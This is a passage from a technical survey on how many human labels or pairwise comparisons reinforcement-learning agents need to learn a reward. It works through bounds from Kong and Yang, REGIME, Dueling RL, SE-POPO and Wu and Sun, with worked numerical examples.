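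Kong and Yang also state that dim is of order d for the logistic model, but the constant can be large. Russo and Van Roy's bound contains the factor r², where r is the ratio between the steepest and the flattest slope of the logistic curve over the range in use. If the probability of a "good" answer runs from 0.7% to 99.3%, r is about 38 and r² about 1,400. The bound therefore gets worse when a person is nearly certain about some items, although such answers ought to help.

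Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that a version of the dimension based on the logistic loss can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. But their lower bound divides that size by 4,300 in the exponent, so the bound is weak at realistic sizes.

### Why dim²/Δ² labels are enough

The proof shows that after N questions, the fitted function is close to f\* at every item in the pool, including items the agent never asked about.

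Least squares guarantees that the fitted function is close to f\* only on the list of questions. With high probability, the squared differences between the two functions on that list sum to at most β², which is of order log(1/δ) + dim·log N. The two functions are therefore one of the pairs that the agent considered when it computed disagreements, so the final disagreement at any pool item is an upper bound on the fitting error there.

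The next step, which adapts an argument by Russo and Van Roy, limits how often the disagreement can be large. Suppose L of the listed items had a disagreement above some level s when the agent chose them. Go through them in order and put each into the first group whose existing members it is s-independent of, opening a new group if necessary. By definition, no group can grow beyond the s-eluder dimension, which I write here as E in the formulas. If L is large, there must be many groups, and some item must depend on about L/E − 1 of them. Two functions that differ by more than s at this item have squared differences adding up to more than s² on each of those groups. Since the total over the whole list is at most β²,

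L ≤ (β²/s² + 1)·E.

If we rank the disagreements from largest to smallest, the inequality implies that the k-th largest is at most about β√(E/k), except for the first few. Summing these bounds over N questions gives about 2β√(E·N), which is of order dim·√N, ignoring logarithms.

The agent always picks the item with the largest disagreement, and the disagreement at an item never rises, because each addition to the list can only rule out pairs of functions. After N picks, the largest disagreement in the pool is therefore at most the average over the picks, which is of order dim/√N. Choosing N of order dim²/Δ² reduces this to Δ/2. The fitted function is then within Δ/2 of f\* throughout the pool, and replacing it with a function from the finite list adds at most another Δ/2. Since f\* is more than Δ away from one half, the estimate falls on the correct side. Repeating the procedure for H time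 steps multiplies the number of questions by H.

Kong and Yang gave the bound as Õ(H·dim) in a workshop abstract. Their published paper has dim² instead of dim, and the proof also gives dim².

### Why ε disappears

With real-valued rewards, the loss from errors in the fitted reward shrinks gradually as labels accumulate. Here, the loss within the pool drops to zero once the estimate for every item is on the correct side of one half. The margin Δ replaces the ε in other bounds because it determines how precisely the agent must know f\*.

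The number of episodes still depends on ε. With a table of S states and A actions, the agent needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The episodes have to reach every state-action pair that could matter, because the agent learns correct labels only for pairs in the pool.

In a linear MDP, the agent may later meet states that it never saw while exploring. The non-negative features make it possible to bound the reward errors on those states. If exploration passed through a hidden category m times, an estimated reward that is right on all m samples is wrong on at most a fraction of about dim/m of the states that the category leads to. Categories that exploration seldom reached are also hard for any other policy to reach. This requires many more episodes, of order A²d⁵dim³H⁴/ε².

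Kong and Yang compare their result with standard algorithms, which observe a reward at every step and need at least on the order of 1/ε² observations. The comparison shows how many fewer labels an agent needs when it doesn't have to observe a reward at every step. The paper doesn't prove a matching lower bound, so fewer than dim²/Δ² labels might be enough.

The binary reward matters as much as the margin. In an appendix, Kong and Yang allow the grades 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and require the average answer to stay more than Δ away from every boundary between neighbouring grades. These boundaries are 1/n apart, so Δ must be smaller than 1/(2n), which is 0.25 for three grades (bad, average and good) and 0.05 for eleven. Approximating a real-valued reward to within η takes about 1/(2η) grades, so Δ must be below η, and 1/Δ² is then larger than 1/η². With finer grading, the number of queries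 therefore again rises with the precision required.

### How large the bound is

For a horizon of 10 and dim = 20, H·dim²/Δ² is about 44,000 when the margin is 0.3 and 1.6 million when it is 0.05. With the logarithms included, Kong and Yang's formula for the number of questions per time step is a constant times

(dim² + dim·log(1/δ))·log²(dim)/Δ².

The logarithms alone raise the 44,000 to about 520,000 for an overall failure probability of 5%, and the paper leaves the constant unspecified.

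The bound is too high in at least one case, when the states have no features in common. The reward is then a table with SA unrelated entries per time step, and dim is about SA. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 20 and a margin of 0.3, H·dim²/Δ² is about 36 million. Majority voting needs 67 answers for each of the 8,000 entries, or 536,000 in total, to get all of them right with 95% probability. Kong and Yang's rule would also spread its questions evenly over the table, because the entry with the fewest answers has the largest disagreement. Since the rule behaves like majority voting, the bound is too high because the analysis sets N far higher than the rule needs.

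The square is also avoidable for the linear model. The proof makes the fit accurate for all functions in F simultaneously, which contributes a factor of dim to β². But the agent only needs to be right at the M items in its pool, and it fixes its questions before it sees any answers. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a standard result on the design of experiments, it can spread N questions so that the squared uncertainty width is at most d/N at every item, apart from rounding and with no λ in the design matrix. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a wrong label at any one item to exp(−2NΔ²/d). To get all M right with probability 1−δ, it is enough to ask

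N = d·ln(M/δ)/(2Δ²)

questions per time step. This is d times the majority-vote formula. The pool grows as ε shrinks, so ε returns, but only inside a logarithm.

| Noise margin Δ | H·dim²/Δ² | With Kong and Yang's logarithms | Spread design, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44,000 | 520,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 million | 19 million | 790,000 |

*Labels for H = 10, dim = d = 20 and a 5% overall failure probability. The third column still lacks an unspecified constant. The last column assumes a pool of one million items per time step and includes all constants except rounding.*

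Even the numbers in the last column are far larger than the few thousand comparisons used to train agents to play Atari games. A guarantee that every label in a pool of a million is correct is much stronger than most tasks require.

### When the margin is unknown or sometimes zero

The algorithm uses Δ to decide how many questions to ask, but nobody knows the margin in advance. Kong and Yang's remedy is to guess. The agent tries Δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and runs the procedure each time. After fitting, it checks whether the estimate is more than half the guessed margin away from one half at every pool item. If so, every label in the pool is correct with high probability, even if the guess was wrong, and the agent stops. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but the accompanying text has it right.)

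The agent stops at the latest when its guess first falls to the true margin Δ or below, so the last guess is never less than half of Δ. Each round needs about four times as many labels as the one before, so the last round uses most of the labels. The total is at most about 5.3 times what the agent would need if it knew Δ, apart from a small adjustment to the failure probability. However, the person has to answer several batches instead of one. The check also relies on F containing f\*, so it cannot detect whether the features miss something the person cares about.

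The problem is harder when the person is almost undecided about some items. Kong and Yang replace the strict margin with a condition that limits how common such items are. Under any policy, the probability of meeting an item with f\* within s of one half must be less than c·s^α, for constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1. The agent then sets Δ so small that only a few items in its pool are likely to fall inside the margin, and accepts errors on those. This requires Δ to be about K^(−1/α), where K is the number of episodes. Because K grows like 1/ε², the number of labels grows like 1/ε^(4/α).

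Halving ε multiplies the number of labels by 16 even in the best case, α = 1, and by 256 when α = ½. For ordinary numerical ratings, the factor is only 4. Part of the reason is that the reward is binary. An action rated good in 51% of answers is worth a full point, and one rated good in 49% is worth nothing. Mistakes about borderline actions therefore lose as much reward as any others, and they are the hardest to avoid. If the reward were f\* itself, confusing these two actions would lose only 0.02.

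### Asking the same person again

The assumption that answers are independent matters most when the list contains the same item many times, as it must when there are more questions than distinct items. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) proves a guarantee for majority votes under the same assumption, but the guarantee doesn't cover correlated answers for items near the boundary between yes and no, where repetition would be most needed.

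Research on grouping items with human help often assumes the opposite, that repeating a question always produces the same answer. In *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017), for example, a person says whether two items belong together and is wrong with some probability below one half. Under this model, a judge who is right 80% of the time leaves about a fifth of an unstructured table mislabelled, however often the agent asks.

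Asking different people helps only if they make different mistakes. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) gives the example of online workers who all copy the first result of the same web search. The paper calls independence between answers unrealistic but assumes it to keep the analysis tractable.

Features make the problem less severe. With 20 features and a million items in the pool, the agent can ask about thousands of different items with similar features instead of repeating one question. If the person's mistakes on these items are unrelated, they average out in the fit. A consistent bias remains, because a person who always underrates cautious driving gives the same wrong answer in every similar situation. The fitted function then reproduces this bias, and the agent learns to drive recklessly.

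If each question goes to a new person chosen at random, the independence assumption holds. But then f\*(z) is the share of people who would call z good, and the "true" reward is the majority opinion. On a question that splits people 52 to 48, the margin is below 0.02 even if every person is certain.

### The simulations

Kong and Yang tested the method on small random environments with two time steps and 20 states. The agent had 10 actions at the first step and 3 at the second. Simulated answers followed the linear model with five features, and they removed states that violated the chosen margin. Exploration took 2,000 environment steps, and they averaged the results over 100 trials. A passive version of the algorithm differed only in drawing its questions uniformly at random from the same pool.

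With Δ = 0.05, the active version needed about 70 labels to find a 0.02-optimal policy, while the passive version needed about 200. The active version needed about 150 labels to find a 0.01-optimal policy. With 100 labels, the average loss was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02, 0.02 for a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1.

The bound is far above these figures. For H = 2, dim = 5 and Δ = 0.05, H·dim²/Δ² is 20,000, more than 100 times the 150 labels the agent used. One reason for the gap is that Δ describes the most doubtful item, and most others are much clearer. Another is that a policy can be nearly optimal even when many labels are wrong, as long as the errors concern actions the policy would not take.

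The experiment supports choosing questions actively, but only on a tiny problem. Each episode begins in the same state, so the agent can meet at most 10 different pairs at the first step and 60 at the second. With 150 labels, it could have asked about each pair twice. Two answers that may be right only 55% of the time give little information about a single pair, so the agent must have gained a lot from the five features that the pairs share. The simulated person also satisfied every assumption of the theorem, including independent answers and a response model that the agent knew to be linear. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method would work with real people.

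### Existing data and less demanding margins

The agent doesn't have to collect its own data. In a variant for tables, Kong and Yang start from a fixed dataset of transitions without rewards, apply the same rule for choosing questions, and obtain the same bound on labels. The agent then plans pessimistically, subtracting a penalty from actions that appear rarely in the data. Its loss is at most

2H·√(S·log(SAHK/δ)) × (the expected sum of 1/√(n+1) along the optimal policy's path),

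where n is the number of times the dataset contains the pair at each step. The dataset thus has to cover what the optimal policy does, but it can omit everything else. If it omits part of that path, extra labels cannot make up for the missing transitions. (*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* also deals with choosing which rewards to label in a fixed dataset, but the goal there is the best final policy under a fixed budget.)

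Later work has done more to relax the margin condition than to lower the rate. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a learner that sees items one at a time, predicts the right label for each, and decides whether to ask a noisy expert. The learner asks only if its prediction is so close to a tie that the remaining uncertainty could reverse it, so it stops asking about items whose labels are already clear. Kong and Yang's rule may keep selecting such items because it doesn't use the answers to choose queries, but it allows all the queries to be sent in a single batch, which this learner cannot do.

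For a linear model, the number of questions is at most about

T_s + d²/s²,

up to logarithmic factors, where T_s is the number of items with a margin of s or less. The bound holds for every s, so the best choice applies automatically. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 items have margins between 0.01 and 0.1, that the rest are clearer, and that d = 5. Setting s = 0.1 gives 2,600 questions, ignoring constants. A bound that used the smallest margin everywhere would give 250,000, which is more than the number of items. Mistakes on doubtful items also cost less here than in Kong and Yang's model, because Sekhari and colleagues measure the loss by agreement with the expert's noisy answers, and on those items even the best prediction is often wrong.

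The d² remains, as the product of the eluder dimension and the difficulty of the regression. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence on a quantity like the eluder dimension is unavoidable in the worst case for any learner with comparably low regret. If the items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution instead of forming an arbitrary sequence, the disagreement coefficient, which is smaller, can replace the eluder dimension.

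They extend the method to reinforcement learning with an expert who names the right action in a state instead of judging actions as good or bad. The number of questions then depends on how often the expert is unsure in states that the expert's own ideal policy would visit. Doubts about other states don't add to the number, even if the learner visits those states during training. In driving, for example, the expert has to be reliable about ordinary traffic but may be unsure what to do after the car leaves the road.

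## Bounds for comparisons between trajectories

To learn a reward from comparisons, the agent needs a model of how people's answers depend on that reward, and most theorems use the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(τ) for the total reward of trajectory τ. The model assumes that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two equally good trajectories each win half the time. A trajectory that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of the time.

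### What a comparison can identify

The food robot's two routes have returns of 1.2 and 0.96, so the person prefers the corn route with a probability of 56%. The cherry lies on both routes, so its reward cancels out. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's return doesn't change the answers, so comparisons reveal only differences in return. These differences are enough to rank policies but not to show whether the best policy is any good, because two terrible routes can produce the same answers as two excellent ones.

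The agent can only infer how large a difference is from how often the person picks the worse trajectory. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify if the function σ is unknown, even when there are only two candidates for it. The same can happen if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose action X always earns 1, while action Y earns 10 with a probability of 10% and 0.5 otherwise, or 1.45 on average. The person ranks 10 above 1 and 1 above 0.5, and would give the same answers if the 10 were a 2. But Y would then earn only 0.65 on average, so X would be the better choice.

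In the same example, Y has the higher average reward, but a perfect judge prefers X's outcome 90% of the time and a Bradley–Terry judge prefers it 56% of the time. The policy that wins the most comparisons therefore need not have the highest expected reward, as *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) also explains.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) avoid this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* by asking a perfect judge which of two batches of trajectories is better on average. With seven trajectories per batch, Y wins 52% of the time. Their general guarantee requires batches on the order of D²/g² trajectories, where D is the largest possible return and g is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. Here D²/g² is about 490, so the judge could have to watch hundreds of trajectories to answer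 a single query.

### Why near-certain comparisons reveal little

The slope of σ at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and its inverse is 2 + e^x + e^(−x). The curvature factor κ is the largest value of this inverse over all possible return differences. If no two trajectories differ by more than R, then

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

(Zhan and colleagues, whose algorithm uses this factor, print 2R in the exponents, but their own definition gives R.)

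| Return difference R | Better trajectory wins | κ | Comparisons to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

The last column follows from a standard statistical result. If the agent estimates a difference x from n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error is about the square root of (2 + e^x + e^(−x))/n. The worse trajectory wins about once in 150 comparisons at a difference of 5, and about once in 400 at a difference of 6. The agent can hardly tell the two cases apart until it has seen the worse trajectory win several times.

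With Kong and Yang's good-or-bad labels, the agent needs the fewest queries when the answers are nearly certain, because it only needs to know which label is more likely. A comparison also shows quickly which trajectory is better, but an agent that has to average over uncertain outcomes needs to know by how much. In the example above, Y is the better action only if its rare reward exceeds 5.5. If the agent compares this reward only with X's reward of 1, it needs about 270 answers, all favoring Y's reward, to be 95% confident that Y's reward exceeds 5.5. Comparing outcomes that are closer in value would be more informative.

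### Exploring first and comparing later

Zhan and colleagues apply the strategy of exploring first and asking later to comparisons. Their algorithm, REGIME, has six steps:

1. The agent explores without rewards until it has an accurate model of the environment.
2. For each policy π, the agent uses the model to compute the expected features φ(π), which are the features that the policy collects on average over an episode. It then picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in poorly measured directions. If x is the difference between their expected features, this is the pair with the largest uncertainty width √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). The agent adds xxᵀ to the design matrix Σ and repeats until it has N pairs.
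3. The agent runs both policies in each pair once and records the two trajectories.
4. People compare the trajectories in every pair, all in one batch.
5. The agent fits the weights that make the observed answers most probable (maximum likelihood).
6. The agent computes the best policy for the fitted weights.

Suppose the food robot could also take a third route, past the apple and the corn. This route differs from the cherry-and-apple route by 1 in sweetness and 1 in crunch, a larger difference than between any other two routes. With λ = 1, REGIME uses its first eight comparisons on this pair. The answers show how much more the person values crunch than sweetness, but not the sum of the two weights. The ninth comparison is between the cherry-and-apple route and the cherry-and-corn route, and its answer also depends on that sum.

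The agent doesn't use any answers until step 5, so it can use the same trajectories to learn the preferences of several people. The drawback is that in step 2 the agent looks for large differences in features regardless of how much they affect the return. If the features differ a lot, the returns may too, and the answer is then nearly certain in advance.

REGIME finds an ε-optimal policy with

Õ(κ²d²/ε²)

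comparisons. This short form leaves out the horizon and the sizes of the features and weights. If the feature vector at each step has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, the full bound is of order κ²B²L⁴H⁵d² log(1/δ)/ε², up to further logarithms. The theorem states H⁴, but it also multiplies by λ, which must be at least 4HL². One reason for the high power of H is that the reward weights may differ between time steps, so the agent has to fit Hd numbers. With a horizon of 20, H⁵ is 3.2 million, so the short form shows how the count grows with d and ε but is useless as a budget.

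### Where the states and actions went

The label count doesn't include the number of states S or the number of actions A, but both appear in an earlier result from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). In each round, the agent runs two policies, a person compares the resulting trajectories, and the agent updates its estimates. It considers only policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, and picks the two that differ most in directions it has measured poorly. It therefore stops asking about policies that are clearly bad, which REGIME can't do because it chooses all its pairs in advance.

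If the agent knows how the environment works, the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues does not depend on S or A. If it has to learn this as well, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

κd√T + S√(AdT),

leaving out logarithms, factors of H and a smaller term. Regret of C√T means an average loss of C/√T per round, so getting the average loss down to ε takes C²/ε² rounds. The first term then gives κ²d²/ε² and the second gives S²Ad/ε², for a total of

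(S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε².

The S²Ad part comes from learning the environment, but the agent requests a comparison in every round, so this part also increases the number of human labels. REGIME needs about as many trajectories in total, but it collects the ones for learning the environment before anyone labels a comparison, so only the κ²d² part requires labels.

The saving depends on κ. With 100 states, 4 actions, 5 features and ε = 0.1, and without constants or factors of H, the formulas give 20 million comparisons for Pacchiano and colleagues and 65,000 for REGIME when R = 1. When R = 5, they give 77 million and 57 million. Separating exploration from labelling therefore makes little difference when measuring the reward is the harder part of the problem.

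Zhan and colleagues also adapt REGIME to linear MDPs, in which known features determine the transition probabilities. The number of trajectories then no longer depends on S either, and the label count stays the same.

### Comparing single actions

R can be large simply because episodes are long. If every step can earn up to 1 and the horizon is 20, two trajectories can differ by 20, which makes κ about 485 million. To avoid this, Zhan and colleagues propose showing the person one state and two possible actions and asking which action is better, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

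The answer then depends on the actions' advantages. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others. If one wrong action never lowers the return by more than B_adv, then B_adv replaces R in the formula for κ. In a 20-step task where the agent can recover from any single mistake and lose at most 1 in return, κ falls from 485 million to 5.1. The factor of H⁵ in the label count for all time steps also falls to H³.

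The theorem assumes that the advantages are linear in known features, which a linear reward does not guarantee. It also requires the person to know more. To compare two chess moves, they would have to know how the game would continue under perfect play, whereas to compare two finished games they only have to judge what happened. If a single mistake can ruin an episode, as when a robot falls down the stairs, B_adv may be as large as R.

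### Removing the exponential factor

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that the exponential growth comes partly from how comparisons are chosen. They study language models that answer a prompt with a single response. Some training methods compare a response from the current model with one from the original model. Once the current model is much better, its responses win almost every comparison, so the comparisons no longer show which of them are best.

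Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, it trains a model to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent, and the trained model becomes the opponent for the next stage. Training against a much weaker opponent still improves the reward by at least a constant amount, so about R stages are enough to produce a strong opponent. From then on, the differences that matter lie where the logistic curve is steep. If a response is at most 1 better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in winning probability. The total number of comparisons is

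Õ(dR⁷ log M/ε²),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions.

The result requires that the true reward be among the candidates and that the best model not be too far from the original one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also requires the probability of each preference to be linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This d differs from the d in REGIME's bound, because the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability a nonlinear function of the reward. An appendix replaces the linearity condition with a more general complexity measure. Chen and colleagues leave conversations with several turns as an open problem.

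R⁷ also grows quickly. If all other factors are equal and R is at least 2, R⁷ is smaller than κ² only when R exceeds about 6.6, and smaller than κ only when R exceeds about 21.5.

In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the judge, SE-POPO won 73.3% of its test comparisons after three rounds of training. A method without deliberate exploration won 72.4%, and an earlier exploration method won 73.0%. A separate test of the method without deliberate exploration supports the argument about weak opponents. It varied the source of the second response in each comparison. When both responses came from the current model, its win rate against the original model rose from 87% after the second round to 91% after the third. When one response came from the original model, the win rate rose from 87% to only 89%.

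*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also avoids exponential factors, using an algorithm that explores the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its regret bound is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive parameter. The exponent is always above one half, so the bound grows faster with T than the √T bounds above. The result covers only bandits without prompts or states.

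### Why the best pair is hard to find

In step 2 of REGIME, the agent must find the two policies with the largest uncertainty width. This is much harder than ordinary planning, where the return is a sum over time steps and the agent can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state. The uncertainty width instead contains the square of a sum, so the value of visiting one state depends on which others the policy visits. Two visits reinforce each other if they measure the same direction and cancel out if they measure opposite directions.

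The width is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action, and maximizing a convex function is NP-hard in general. Some policy that takes a fixed action in each state attains the maximum, but 100 states and 4 actions allow about 10⁶⁰ such policies. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem remains intractable even with a small table of states and known transition probabilities. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm has the same difficulty. Both label counts therefore assume that the agent can solve a problem for which no efficient method is known.

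### Sampling rewards at random

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace this search with ordinary planning for a random reward. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It fits weights θ̂ to the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws random weights from a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with covariance β²Σ⁻¹, where β sets the overall spread.
3. It computes a nearly optimal policy for the random weights, using any standard reinforcement learning method.
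4. It runs this policy and the previous one and asks a person which trajectory is better.

The random weights vary most in the directions that earlier comparisons measured least. If the robot knows little about how much the person values crunch, some draws will greatly overvalue it, and the robot will then take a crunchy route and learn from the comparison. In the proof, a draw is useful if it does not underestimate the best policy's lead over the previous policy. Each draw has at least an 8.6% chance of being useful if the true weights lie in the current confidence set. This is enough to bound the regret over T rounds by order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors.

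A second version aims only for a good final policy. It centres the random weights on zero, which makes its behaviour during learning poor, and finds an ε-optimal policy after

Õ(κd³/ε²)

comparisons. The answers don't influence which policies this version tries, so people could in principle give all of them at the end.

Compared with REGIME's κ²d²/ε², this bound has one factor of κ fewer and one factor of d more. The new bound is therefore smaller when κ is larger than d, ignoring constants and the factors of H. For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, it gives 64,000 comparisons for R = 1, about the same as REGIME. For R = 5, it gives 1.9 million instead of 57 million. (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their result with (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε², but this is the number of trajectories that REGIME needs, not the number of labels.)

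These figures use the same κ for both methods, but in the new theorem κ covers every return difference that the lengths of the feature and weight vectors allow. The theorem's setting is an infinite-horizon process with discount factor γ, so R becomes 2BL/(1−γ). With B = L = 1 and γ = 0.99, R is 200 and κ is about 10⁸⁷. The method is practical to run, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful for such a task.

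### Choosing comparisons from a batch

Asking for a comparison after every round keeps a person waiting, and many of the comparisons reveal little. A third version of the algorithm therefore collects a batch of trajectory pairs and then selects which ones to show to people. It measures information by the determinant of the design matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller set of plausible weights, because the volume of the ellipsoid that contains them is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant.

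The algorithm keeps collecting pairs until asking about all of them would multiply the determinant by more than 1 + C, where C is a constant such as 1. Each batch has to increase the determinant by this factor, which limits the number of batches. With 5 features, C = 1, λ close to 1 and trajectory features of length at most 10, the theorem bounds the number of batches at about 88 in 10,000 rounds. People can answer the questions within a batch in parallel.

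The algorithm chooses questions by D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments that picks the measurements that maximize the determinant of Σ. Finding the best selection is a hard combinatorial problem, so the algorithm approximates it with a greedy rule. Asking about a pair with feature difference x multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so the rule picks the pair with the largest uncertainty width each time. For λ above 1, it achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. The algorithm stops once the determinant reaches the value it would have if people had compared every pair in the batch once.

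Suppose the batch contains the three possible pairs of the food robot's three routes, and λ = 1. One question about each pair would raise the determinant from 1 to 4.68. The greedy rule first selects the pair made up of the cherry-and-apple and apple-and-corn routes, which raises the determinant to 3. It then selects the same pair again, which raises the determinant to 5, and stops after two questions instead of three. This reduction depends on the second answer being independent of the first.

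Batching and selection increase the regret bound only by a constant factor. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer queries, because in the worst case the number of queries must still grow in proportion to T to keep regret at order √T.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the versions that minimize regret on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They generated the preferences from the simulator's reward function. Each run had 30 rounds with five trajectory pairs per round, so the algorithm could request at most 150 comparisons. All versions performed about as well as a standard method that read the true reward 4,915,200 times. The version with optimal design performed best and requested the fewest comparisons. The versions aimed at a good final policy gave similar results.

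The two counts measure different things, because a comparison covers two trajectories of 150 steps and a reward reading covers one step. Making 150 comparisons therefore means judging 45,000 steps, while each reward reading takes a simulator almost no computation. The experiment still shows that a few comparisons can be enough for a simple task, but not how well the method works with human judges, whose answers may not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

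### Reductions to ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues show that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can often learn from comparisons through an interface between it and the person. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions that still fit the answers roughly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory. If they agree, it returns this number without asking the person. Otherwise it has the person compare the two trajectories many times and converts the share of wins into a reward difference. The agent needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with observed rewards, and the number of comparisons is of order κ²d²/g², where d is here the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement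 Learning* (2025) extends a method for learning from one score per episode to comparisons, with the same guarantee on the number of samples. Reductions like these show that learning from comparisons doesn't require a new theory of exploration, but it can still take many labels. For a table of states and actions with a comparison at each step, the count is H²S²A²κ²/ε². With 100 states and 4 actions, S²A² alone is 160,000. The fixed reference trajectory comes from a random policy, so good trajectories may beat it almost every time, and such one-sided comparisons reveal the least about how good those trajectories are.

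## The trade-off between regret and the number of queries

An agent that explores first and queries rewards afterward does not try to keep its regret low. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm does keep regret low, but it requests a comparison in every round. Wu and Sun let the agent skip the comparison in any round, and they calculate how regret grows as the agent requests fewer comparisons.

### Asking only when sampled rewards disagree

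Their main algorithm is for linear MDPs with a reward that is linear in d features. In each of T rounds, the agent does the following:

1. It fits reward weights to the answers so far and draws random weights around them, as in the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. The covariance is s²Σ⁻¹, where s sets the amount of noise and the design matrix Σ covers only the pairs that a person has compared.
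2. It plans for the random weights by working backwards from the last step. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward. For actions it has hardly tried, it assumes the largest possible future reward.
3. It runs the resulting policy and the previous round's policy once each.
4. It draws many pairs of reward weights from the distribution in step 1 and calculates how much the two members of a pair disagree, on average, about the difference in return between the two trajectories. If this average is above a threshold ε, the agent asks a person which trajectory is better. Otherwise it moves on without an answer.

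In this section, ε is the threshold in step 4, not the accuracy of the final policy.

The average disagreement in step 4 is 2sw/√π, or about 1.13sw, where w is the uncertainty width of the pair. The agent therefore asks whenever the width is above a fixed level. If the food robot keeps comparing the cherry-and-apple route with the cherry-and-corn route, with s = 1 and λ = 1, the average disagreement starts at 1.01 and falls to 0.75 after one answer. The robot stops asking about this pair after 4 answers with ε = 0.5, and after 20 with ε = 0.25.

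The rule measures uncertainty about how much better one trajectory is than the other, not about which one is better. The robot may therefore keep asking even when it is already clear which route the person prefers.

Comparing a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy has a practical advantage over taking both from the same policy, as the method of Christiano and colleagues does. Trajectories from the same policy become more alike as it converges, so comparing them reveals less. Using the previous policy also simplifies the proof, because each policy appears once as the new one and once as the old one. The old policies therefore add the same regret as the new ones, shifted by one round.

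### How the threshold controls both bounds

Wu and Sun count the losses of both policies in each round. They prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most of order

εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

and the number of queries is

Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε²).

Here γ = √(κ + B²), where κ is the curvature factor and B is the largest possible length of the weight vector. A large γ means comparisons reveal the reward slowly.

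The first term in the regret comes from the rounds in which the agent doesn't make a query. In these rounds the width is small, so using the random weights to estimate the difference between the two trajectories gives an error of at most about ε√d. Over T rounds, this adds up to εT√d. The other two terms don't depend on ε, so the agent can't reduce them by making more queries.

If ε = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and ½, and we keep only the powers of T, the first term becomes T^(1−β). This is at least as large as √T, so the regret is of order T^(1−β). The number of queries is of order 1/ε² = T^(2β).

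| β | Regret | Queries | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

*Powers of T only, for T = 1,000,000 rounds.*

In every row, the regret is T divided by the square root of the number of queries, so halving the regret takes four times as many queries. A regret of T^(1−β) means an average loss of a = T^(−β) per round, and the number of queries, T^(2β), is 1/a², which is the familiar 1/ε² rate. If the agent picks one of its T policies at random at the end, that policy's expected loss is also of order a.

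For a fixed threshold, the number of queries hardly depends on T. The agent eventually makes almost no queries, but it may keep losing up to about ε√d each round.

The table shows how the bounds scale but doesn't predict the results of an actual run. For d = 5, H = 20, B = 1 and returns between 0 and 1, κ is 5.1 and the last term of the regret bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constants. Two policies can together lose at most 2 per round, so the theorem's bound is no better than this trivial limit until the agent has completed about 10¹⁴ rounds.

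The query bound is also larger than it needs to be. As with optimal design, each question multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + w². After n questions, the determinant is at most (1 + 4n/d)^d, because the feature differences have length at most 2 and λ = 1. If every question had a width of at least c, n can therefore be at most about d/c², up to a logarithm. The threshold makes c about 0.89ε/s, and Wu and Sun set s to about γ√d. The number of queries is then

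Õ(d²γ²/ε²)

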